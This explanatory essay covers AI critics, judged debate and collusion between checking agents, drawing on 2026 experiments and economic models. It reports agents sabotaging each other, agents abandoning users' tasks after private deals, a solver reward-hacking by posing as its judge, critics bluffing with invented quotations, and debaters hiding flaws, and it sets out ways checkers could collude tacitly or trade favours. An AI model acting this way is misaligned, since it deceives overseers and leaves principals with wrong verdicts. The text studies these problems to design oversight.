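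Asking the single agent to check itself was no substitute. When the researchers asked it to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who planted mistakes in agents' work. Having agents challenge one another's output and adding a separate inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on the code that describes computer chips, found that testing with artificial bugs hid how often reviewers missed real ones.

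### Critics and second opinions at the same cost

A company could spend a critic's budget on asking the same model again, or on asking another model without telling it to object. Comparisons that take cost into account are less favourable to teams. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six arrangements of agents with a single agent on ten sets of tasks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. A debate arrangement scored 9.67 percentage points higher than the single agent on one set of programming problems, but 1.96 points lower over all ten sets, while using 1.39 times as many tokens.

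*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts. With the same budget of reasoning tokens, the single agent did better. The paper's theoretical argument is that a summary cannot contain more information than the material it summarizes, so a handoff between agents can lose information but not add any.

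Their test included critics but gave opposition little chance to work. Each critic had instructions to find flaws in an opponent's answer and then output only an improved answer, so the judge chose between two answers without reading any objection. In the refund case, the judge would have seen two versions of the code and no demonstration of the second payment.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) identifies another limit to the argument. The theorems in favour of a single agent assume that it reasons equally well however much it has already read. If its accuracy falls as its record of the task grows, a fresh agent can do better, as long as starting clean gains more than the handoff loses. This suggests that a critic is most worthwhile on long tasks, where the author may have lost track of an early requirement.

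The benefit of a team also depends on the strength of the model. In *L-MAD* (2026), a test of debate on legal questions, teams on average beat repeated sampling of one model, but for the models that reasoned best alone, repeated sampling was as good or slightly better. The weakest model did worse in a team than alone. Among the chip reviewers, *RTLReviewBench* favours combining different models over asking one model repeatedly, or settling their disagreements by simulation.

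These studies mostly compare ways of reasoning about fixed material, so they probably understate the value of a red-team agent that can run experiments. The chip reviewers, for instance, had no simulator. An agent that tests how the refund code handles a time-out gives the judge new evidence that rereading the code would not provide.

### Invented faults, empty objections and long disputes

An agent told to find faults may find them in sound work. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. The most effective change was asking for the reasoning before the verdict. The paper recommends measuring false rejections explicitly and checking a reviewer's explanations, especially if that reviewer rejects a lot.

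*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives examples of reviewer errors in mathematics. One reviewer insisted that a correct derivation contained an error and proposed a change that led away from the right answer. In a problem about bishops on a chessboard, a reviewer used a formula without justifying it and got 42 instead of 38. The weakest reviewer, by contrast, often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. In one case it approved an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133.

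False reports can also overwhelm the people who review them. The software project curl closed its reward scheme for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). The paper proposes a review method that orders some agents to refute each report, limits what they can see and adds a critic that uses a different model.

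Agents assigned to oppose a claim can still make the same mistake as the others. In one case from the same paper, more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a flaw, which one practical test showed did not exist. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of AI agents in economic theory, rightly concludes that an objection is only a lead until someone checks it, and that a claim that survives an attack has survived only the attempts the attacker made.

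Some critics keep objecting without adding anything. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) examines critics that guide an automated search for good machine-learning models. In one run the search found a strong solution in the first round. The critic praised it in every later round but went on proposing worse alternatives. The system kept the strong solution, but an unguided search might have found better ones in those later rounds.

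*Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* (Ellerman, 2025) describes a similar decline among people. The role can become a ritual, or the advocate may learn to object only within limits that everyone already accepts. Colleagues may also stop criticising because it is no longer their job, another case of diffusion of responsibility. Ellerman recommends rotating the role. Rotating it among copies of the same model would change little, so a company using agents would have to rotate the model or the list of failures to look for.

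Disputes also need a limit on rounds. In the 392 corrected sessions at Isotopes AI, repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid, and 68% of that expense came from the 109 sessions that took six or more extra attempts. A cap would control the cost, but reaching it should not count as approval. If the red-team agent still has an open objection after three rounds, the refund change should stay on hold until the judge rules on the objection.

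### When agents really want different things

The Advocates model assumes that investigators can influence a decision only through the evidence they find. In the example with a 60% chance of success, each advocate wins 24% of the time. If one could prevent the other from searching, it would win 60% of the time. With a reward of $42, that increase would be worth about $15 to it, more than the $10 its own search costs. Agents with enough access might therefore sabotage each other's searches.

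Anthropic tested a conflict of this kind in 2026. It gave three copies of one model the same program to rewrite, but told each to use a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and found that agents on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents made peace only after one had won by force, so a truce did not mean that the agents had behaved well throughout.

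These agents were not critics, and they had incompatible orders, wide access to a shared system and no judge. A company therefore can't use the test to estimate how often a red-team agent would sabotage an author. The test does suggest that the red-team agent should attack a copy of the refund system and have no power to change the author's work. Its goal should be to find out whether the change is faulty, and stopping the release should not count as a success in itself.

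That last restriction has a drawback. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the economic model, shows that investigators who care about their cause are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. An agent that really wanted to stop the release might search harder and would be closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter, but it would also have more reason to interfere with the author.

Agents that settle a conflict between themselves can also leave the principal worse off. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them. In one episode, an agent privately reasoned that the contest it proposed would probably favour its own language and that it should avoid seeming to choose a measure that suited it. An author and a red-team agent could make a similar deal over an objection, so only the judge should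 be able to close objections.

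## Debate before a judge

If only the judge can close an objection, the judge must be able to tell good objections from bad ones. That is hard when both agents know the code far better than the judge does. One proposed solution is judged debate, in which the judge may be a person or a weaker model.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game for training agents. The game has four steps:

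1. Both agents receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both so that they win more often.

After training, a company can use the agents' answers without holding the debates. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend an answer it considers false.

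Suppose one agent, the claimant, says the new refund code never pays twice. The other, the challenger, says it pays twice after a time-out. The claimant answers that every refund carries a reference number and that the bank rejects duplicates. The challenger replies that the code creates a new number for each attempt. The judge can then settle the dispute by reading the line that creates the number, provided that neither agent can fake that line.

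The proposal rests on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because an opponent can refute a false story by exposing any one false part of it. The debate can therefore follow a single line of argument, as long as the judge treats one proven falsehood as enough to lose. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered, so human judges may need explicit instructions to apply this rule.

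### Ten rounds to check 1,024 numbers

Suppose the shop made 1,024 refunds last month, and the claimant says they came to $51,340. The true total is $51,240, but the judge has no time to add them up.

The claimant must give a figure for each half of the list, say $25,700 for the first 512 refunds and $25,640 for the rest. The judge checks that the two figures add up to the claimed total. Because that total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The challenger has added up the list, knows that the first half comes to $25,600, and picks that half. The claimant must then give a figure for each of its two quarters, and so on.

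Each round halves the disputed range, so ten rounds narrow 1,024 (2¹⁰) refunds to one. The claimant says it was $150, but the record shows $50. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number.

The claimant can spread the false $100 over several ranges but can't remove it, because the parts of every split have to add up to a total that is already wrong. If the claimant had told the truth, the challenger could only have picked correct ranges and would have lost when the judge looked up the last refund. A list of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit.

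### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. Their judge works in polynomial time, so the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

| What the judge does | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | P: those it can solve itself |
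| Checks a solution from one agent | NP: those where a short proof can confirm a "yes" |
| Judges a debate | PSPACE: those a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took |

PSPACE is very large. It contains, for example, the problem of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The form of a debate explains why it reaches so far:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

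The formula is true if the claimant has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, the claimant has an answer *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts the claim *q*. In that case the claimant can win whatever the challenger says. Otherwise, the challenger can win. Any PSPACE question can take this form, so each has a polynomial-time judge before whom perfect play leads to the right answer.

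The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly, with no limit on computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The agents must also oppose each other rather than collude. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry in particular that people accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with the assumption about computing power. In the original theory, the honest agent might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. The paper presents debates that an honest agent can win with a polynomial number, even against a dishonest agent that uses exponentially many. But the agents have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For the refund system, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism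 of every piece of code.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute over the refund total, the challenger could work out which half was wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions and found that this is often impossible, because a dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

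One illustration of how a dishonest agent can win a debate uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. Nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest agent claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the challenger can't tell which without factoring the number. If the challenger guesses, the claimant splits the chosen range in the same way, and this repeats until the range is small enough for the judge to check. That range almost certainly contains no factor, so the claimant wins even though both agents know that the claim is false.

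A judge could learn to distrust that trick, but the physics arguments were harder to spot. The dishonest debater would pick a statement that supported the wrong answer, sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true, argue for it, and then repeat the process. No single statement looks suspicious, but if ten of them are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand.

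The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones may be long too. An expert may know an answer from experience but need many more steps to justify it to a layperson. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can check may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short. A debate can therefore explore only part of the argument, so a flaw can stay hidden in the rest.

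Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust an argument only if checking steps at random would be enough to expose a flaw in it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. Large software systems can present the same difficulty. A shop's accounts may show that it paid out too much last month, while neither debating agent can say which of forty connected programs is responsible.

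### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, gives the challenger an easier task. One agent, the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true and how the claims depend on one another, but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. It splits that claim further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

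Suppose the prover claims that a number has no factors and splits this into ten claims, each covering one range of possible factors. One range contains a factor, but neither agent knows which. The estimator says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). Because the estimator has said that one claim is false, it can reject the overall claim without finding the factor.

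Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always find estimates that the prover can't beat by much on average. Finding them takes more computation than the prover uses, and their bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

An honest prover also needs a guarantee that it can win, which requires that it can answer every smaller claim that comes up and that its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

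An argument that needs every one of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000 if the prover sets it out all at once. Splitting it in half at each level lowers ρ to 2. But the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, that is 1/2,048, which would be a very weak training signal compared with a possible reward of up to 1 in the last round.

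A true but delicate argument can therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. To defend the refund code, the prover would need enough tests that the conclusion would hold even if a few were unreliable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

The first attempt to use the method with trained language models failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The agents either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. This suggests that ordinary training may not produce agents that play close to their best. The theorem concerns only such agents, so the result doesn't refute it.

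### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate with images rather than language. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. The researchers then had an honest and a dishonest agent take turns revealing pixels. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. The 74.4% figure is the fairer comparison with 59.4%, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits.

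Tests with language came later and gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and other recent papers trace the history. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely and let them ask questions and decide when to stop. Debate then beat consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer unopposed. Khan and colleagues found the same with language models in 2024, again with a hidden story.

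In another 2024 study, which covered mathematics, programming and logic, the gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provided early evidence that training debaters to win can also make the judge more accurate.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues resembles the refund case because the judge could see both the task and the proposed answer. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

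The researchers scored the judges on a 100-point scale (macro-F1) that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem instead of summarising the debaters' arguments.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
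|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility seen in teams.

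Five pairs are too few to show which of these two conditions matters more, especially since the same pairs failed both. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions cut the first pair's gain from 14 points to 7.3. A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and put more weight on the judge's ability, concluding that debate helps once that ability is above a certain level.

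In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For a single verdict, then, the useful part of the debate was one independent critique. In Irving and colleagues' theory, debate needs many rounds to narrow a dispute down, but here the judge could test the critic's counterexample immediately.

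### What debaters learn when they train

Most experiments only instruct existing models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters, as the original proposal intended. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. The model in training may therefore learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves.

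A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the same model acted as the critic, attacking the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, judged each exchange eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so a solver that won six of the eight received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One comparison group trained in the same way but without a critic, and another trained on the true answers to show how much improvement was possible.

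At its best, the solver got 72.6% of new problems right without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic's two-point gain is modest, but it matters more that the critic kept accuracy near its peak as training went on. Without it, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and a company without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Without a critic, the solver began to use crude tricks, inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The critic seems to have prevented this, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand how.

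In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions but earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed that but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally end with the critic exploiting the judge unless designers restrict the players.

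A rebuttal helped in one version of this experiment. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and most of its written answer, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the solver reply once brought accuracy almost back to the normal judge's level. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their critics were not trained to win and seldom made up objections.

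Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's answers improved there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit as training continued. One difference is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

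The answers could improve while the verdicts got worse because a solver that faces a harsh critic can still do better by being right, even if it loses most of the time. Worse verdicts may be acceptable when the purpose of the debate is to train the solver, but not when a company needs a verdict on one refund change, because a critic of this kind would also block good code.

### People as judges

Debate can partly correct human judges' mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. In the main test, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to defend one of the statements, and chose again. About half the participants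 began with a mistaken belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. A debate that only confused people into guessing would have produced about half of the 16-point gain, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Other participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

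The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief, to imitate mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further from the truth after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps an assigned belief may be following its instructions.

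Human judges are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: technical jargon, extra length, faulty logic or repeated emphasis on an early impression. The researchers assigned the tricks sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the tricks moved 8.6% of verdicts towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

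That average may be higher than ordinary rhetoric would produce, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. No single trick had a clear effect. But nobody had trained the debaters to find what works on people, and a trained debater might well find stronger tricks.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used a manipulative trick, and those who did were less likely to choose it (48% compared with 63%). Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Asking judges what evidence supports each claim before they decide may help, but the study did not test this.

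Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They should have been more cautious about this difference, because the study used only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier to solve.

### Panels of judges

If individual judges are unreliable, a company might use several. Carro and colleagues found that individual people were right 61.3% of the time after the debates. Combining their verdicts by a simple vote raised this to 62.5%, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised it to 65.3%. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right about 67% of the time, but judges who have all read the same debate are not independent.

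Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than the number of judges. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 27.6% of the verdicts. A company that relied on them would need another way to decide the remaining cases.

Letting the human judges talk after the debate made no difference (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to agree, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven copies were no better than panels of three. Seven judges with different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the case.

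The mixed panels were better at telling whether a minority was right. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A company that wants AI judges to discuss a case should therefore use different models. If it uses copies of one model, it should count their votes without discussion.

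### Why the results differ

The four studies from 2026 with detailed results measured different things in different conditions, so their gains can't be ranked:

| | What the judge saw | Debaters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Task, answer and critique | Prompted, free to agree | The proposer's defence alone | Verdicts better by up to 15.7 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | Task, answer and critique | Trained | Training without a critic | Answers better by 2.1 points at best, with less decline |
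| Carro and colleagues (people) | The debate only | Prompted, with assigned sides | The judges' earlier opinions | Verdicts better by 16.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues | The debate only | Prompted, with assigned sides | The same debate without tricks | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the trick |

Much of the early disagreement about debate comes from differences in what the judge can see. If the judge can't read the story being debated, two debaters who quote different passages will reveal more of it than one. Debate then helps partly by giving the judge more evidence, which is useful but doesn't show that the judge reasons any better. This advantage mostly disappears when the judge has the whole text.

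The judge's ability to check the debaters' claims matters even more. A judge can run a program on a critic's counterexample and see the program fail, however the critic writes. In a debate about a detective story, the judge has only the debaters' accounts to go on, so their style affects the verdict more. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues expect mathematics to be easier than questions without a clear right answer. Nobody has yet shown that debate training works on such questions, where people most need help.

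Experiments with prompted debaters also provide little evidence about what happens under training. A critic that behaves honestly when first asked to object may learn to bluff after being rewarded thousands of times for winning. Training changed the solver too, and the main benefit of debate in Kenton and colleagues' study appeared only after the version without a critic had begun to decline.

Debate looks better against some baselines than others. Several early studies assigned the lone consultant a wrong answer half the time, so in those cases the judge heard only arguments for that answer. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own answer, which is a harder baseline for debate to beat and closer to what a company would do without debate.

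The refund change suits debate in most of these respects. The company can give the judge the code, the requirements and a working copy of the payment system, so the judge can run the challenger's time-out test instead of comparing two descriptions of it. The company should first measure whether the challenger finds faults that the judge misses, and whether the judge still runs the tests when it has a critique to read. A better debater will not help if the judge only summarises the two sides, as the gpt-oss judge mostly did.

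## How agents that should check one another come to collude

The theory of debate assumes that the challenger wants to defeat the claimant. Suppose, though, that the same two agents argue over every release and swap roles each time. The challenger has found the double refund, but next week it will have to defend its own code. If it can expect the other agent to overlook flaws in that code, it may do better by keeping quiet now. The judge hears no objection and approves the change.

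Economists have studied collusion for decades, in companies where supervisors protect their workers and in markets where rivals keep prices high. Their models apply fairly well to AI agents, but there is less experimental evidence than theory.

### Three explanations for the same silence

Suppose two checkers have read the refund change and neither has reported the fault. The record of verdicts would be the same under each of three explanations. The checkers may have explicitly agreed, in private messages, to go easy on each other. They may have colluded tacitly, without ever discussing it, because each learned that the other rejects its work whenever it reports a fault, and both stopped reporting. Or they may run on the same model, and neither thought of a time-out.

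Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that tacit collusion need not involve any communication. It is called collusion because its outcome can look just like a cartel's. It lasts because each party expects the others to retaliate if it stops cooperating. Agents that merely think alike would behave the same way without that expectation, even if they had never met.

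| | What keeps the checkers quiet | What would reveal it | What might end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | A promise | Their messages, if someone can read them | Closing the channel |
| Tacit collusion | The prospect of retaliation or a returned favour | One checker reports a fault, and the other becomes harsher towards it | Partners that will not meet again |
| Similarity | A shared blind spot | Each checker misses the fault even when it works alone on a stranger's code | A different model, or different information |

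A company that picks the wrong explanation will probably pick the wrong remedy. For example, closing the agents' communication channel does little to stop tacit collusion, and giving them new partners does nothing to fix a shared blind spot.

Two of Anthropic's experiments in 2026 show how similarity can hurt the agents themselves, in ways that effective collusion would have avoided. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does it. The agents, who could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy, all betrayed one another at once and ruined their total score. In the other experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

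The company often wants its agents to cooperate, as when a swarm shares a forum to find security flaws. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use the word collusion only when a group within a team coordinates to steer the team away from its assigned objective. They give two examples of private messages between a pair of agents dividing up classroom chores. In the first, an agent says it will copy the posters because it is good at that, and suggests that its partner take another task so that they don't duplicate work. In the second, the pair plan to keep nudging their classmates towards the posters so that they can avoid the heavy work themselves. Only the second is collusion, because the pair is working against the team.

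Whether collusion harms the principal also depends on who the principal is. Two shops whose pricing agents keep prices high may be pleased with them, while the customers lose. If a company had set the same two agents to bid against each other for its business, the company itself would pay too much.

### The price of a checker's silence

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published what is now the standard model of a supervisor who protects the supervised. As *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes it, a principal who has no time to watch an agent work hires a supervisor. The agent knows whether conditions are favourable. When they are, it would like to pretend otherwise so that it can produce less and blame the conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions, which it can hide but cannot forge.

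If the supervisor and the agent can't make a deal, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, and the supervisor has no reason to lie. Once deals are possible, even a small bribe is worth taking, because a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding the proof. The principal therefore has to pay the supervisor for proof, at least as much as the supervisor could get for hiding it.

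Suppose that hiding the double refund is worth 100 to the agent that wrote it, and that 40% of any side payment is lost because the agents have to disguise it. The writing agent will offer at most 100, of which the checker receives 60. The company's reward for reporting the fault must therefore be at least 60. In general,

*R* ≥ (1 − *k*) · *B*

where *R* is the reward, *B* is what hiding the fault is worth and *k* is the share of the payment that gets lost. Tirole's own model has no such loss, so the reward there would have to be 100.

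The reward may cost the company less than it seems. If one review in twenty ends with a proven fault, a reward of 60 averages 3 per review, and the company can lower the checker's fixed pay per review by that 3. In Tirole's model, this solves the problem completely if the supervisor doesn't mind an uncertain income. A supervisor that dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it. The principal then also reduces the agent's bonus for good results so that there is less to hide, and the agent works less hard as a result. AI agents may not dislike risk as employees do, but that depends on how their developers trained them.

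If the reward is too large, the writing agent could plant a fault for the checker to find. Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge proof doesn't prevent this, since a planted fault is a real one. The writing agent loses 100 when it is caught, so to compensate it the checker would have to send about 167 for 100 to arrive. With a reward between 60 and 167, the agents gain nothing by hiding existing faults or planting new ones.

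*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an earlier version of the work, gives an example that resembles a lead agent with helpers. A contractor inspects a sample of a subcontractor's pieces and reports the number of faulty ones to the customer. The customer can't judge quality and would like to pay less when the contractor reports many faults, hoping that the contractor will pass the penalty on to the subcontractor. But the contractor and subcontractor do better by reporting few faults and sharing the money, which makes the inspection worthless to the customer. A company that lowers a lead agent's score for every fault in its helpers' work gives the lead the same reason not to report them.

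The result changes if the customer later sees evidence of the true quality. In the shop example, the bank's records would eventually show the second payments, so the company could base part of the checker's reward on them. The delay is a drawback, particularly if the checker's task has ended by then.

### What agents could pay one another with

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told management little about their shops. He also argued that long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce, which might explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

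Agents have several things to trade. An agent could give a second agent part of its computing budget, share a password, do some of the second agent's work or praise it in a rating that decides who gets the next assignment. The second agent would have a reason to trade only if it had some use for what it was offered. An agent trained to complete tasks probably does, because more computing time or a lenient review helps it finish.

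The simplest way for one agent to reward another's silence is to stay silent in return. This leaves no transfer to trace, and neither agent needs to own anything. But the agent that stays silent first has to trust the other to do the same later. In Tirole's model, the colluding parties can sign a binding secret contract. AI agents have no court to enforce such a contract, so they would have to rely on meeting again and remembering what happened last time.

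### How rivals keep a deal that nobody wrote down

Ivaldi and colleagues use a pricing game to explain how repeated meetings can replace a contract. In the game, *n* sellers offer the same product and have the same costs. If they all charge a high price, they share a total profit of π in each round, so each gets π/*n*. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π in that round. The others then drop their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit afterwards.

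Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller gives to profit in the next round relative to this one. Sticking to the high price pays if

(π/*n*) · (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π

The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers can sustain the high price only if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.67, and eight only if it is at least 0.875. If the total profit is 240 a round and δ is 0.8, each of three sellers gets 80 a round, which is worth 400 over time (80 / 0.2). That is more than the single gain of 240 from undercutting, so the high price holds. Each of eight sellers gets 30 a round, worth only 150 over time, so undercutting is more profitable and the high price collapses. If δ rises to 0.9, the high price is worth 300 to each of the eight, and it holds.

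The discount factor δ can also represent the probability of another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), and the condition is that *n* sellers must expect at least *n* rounds. Agents that may meet hundreds of times can easily satisfy this, and frequent price changes make it even easier. If two sellers could change their prices only once every seven periods, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.91, because a seller that undercut the other would profit for longer before the other could respond.

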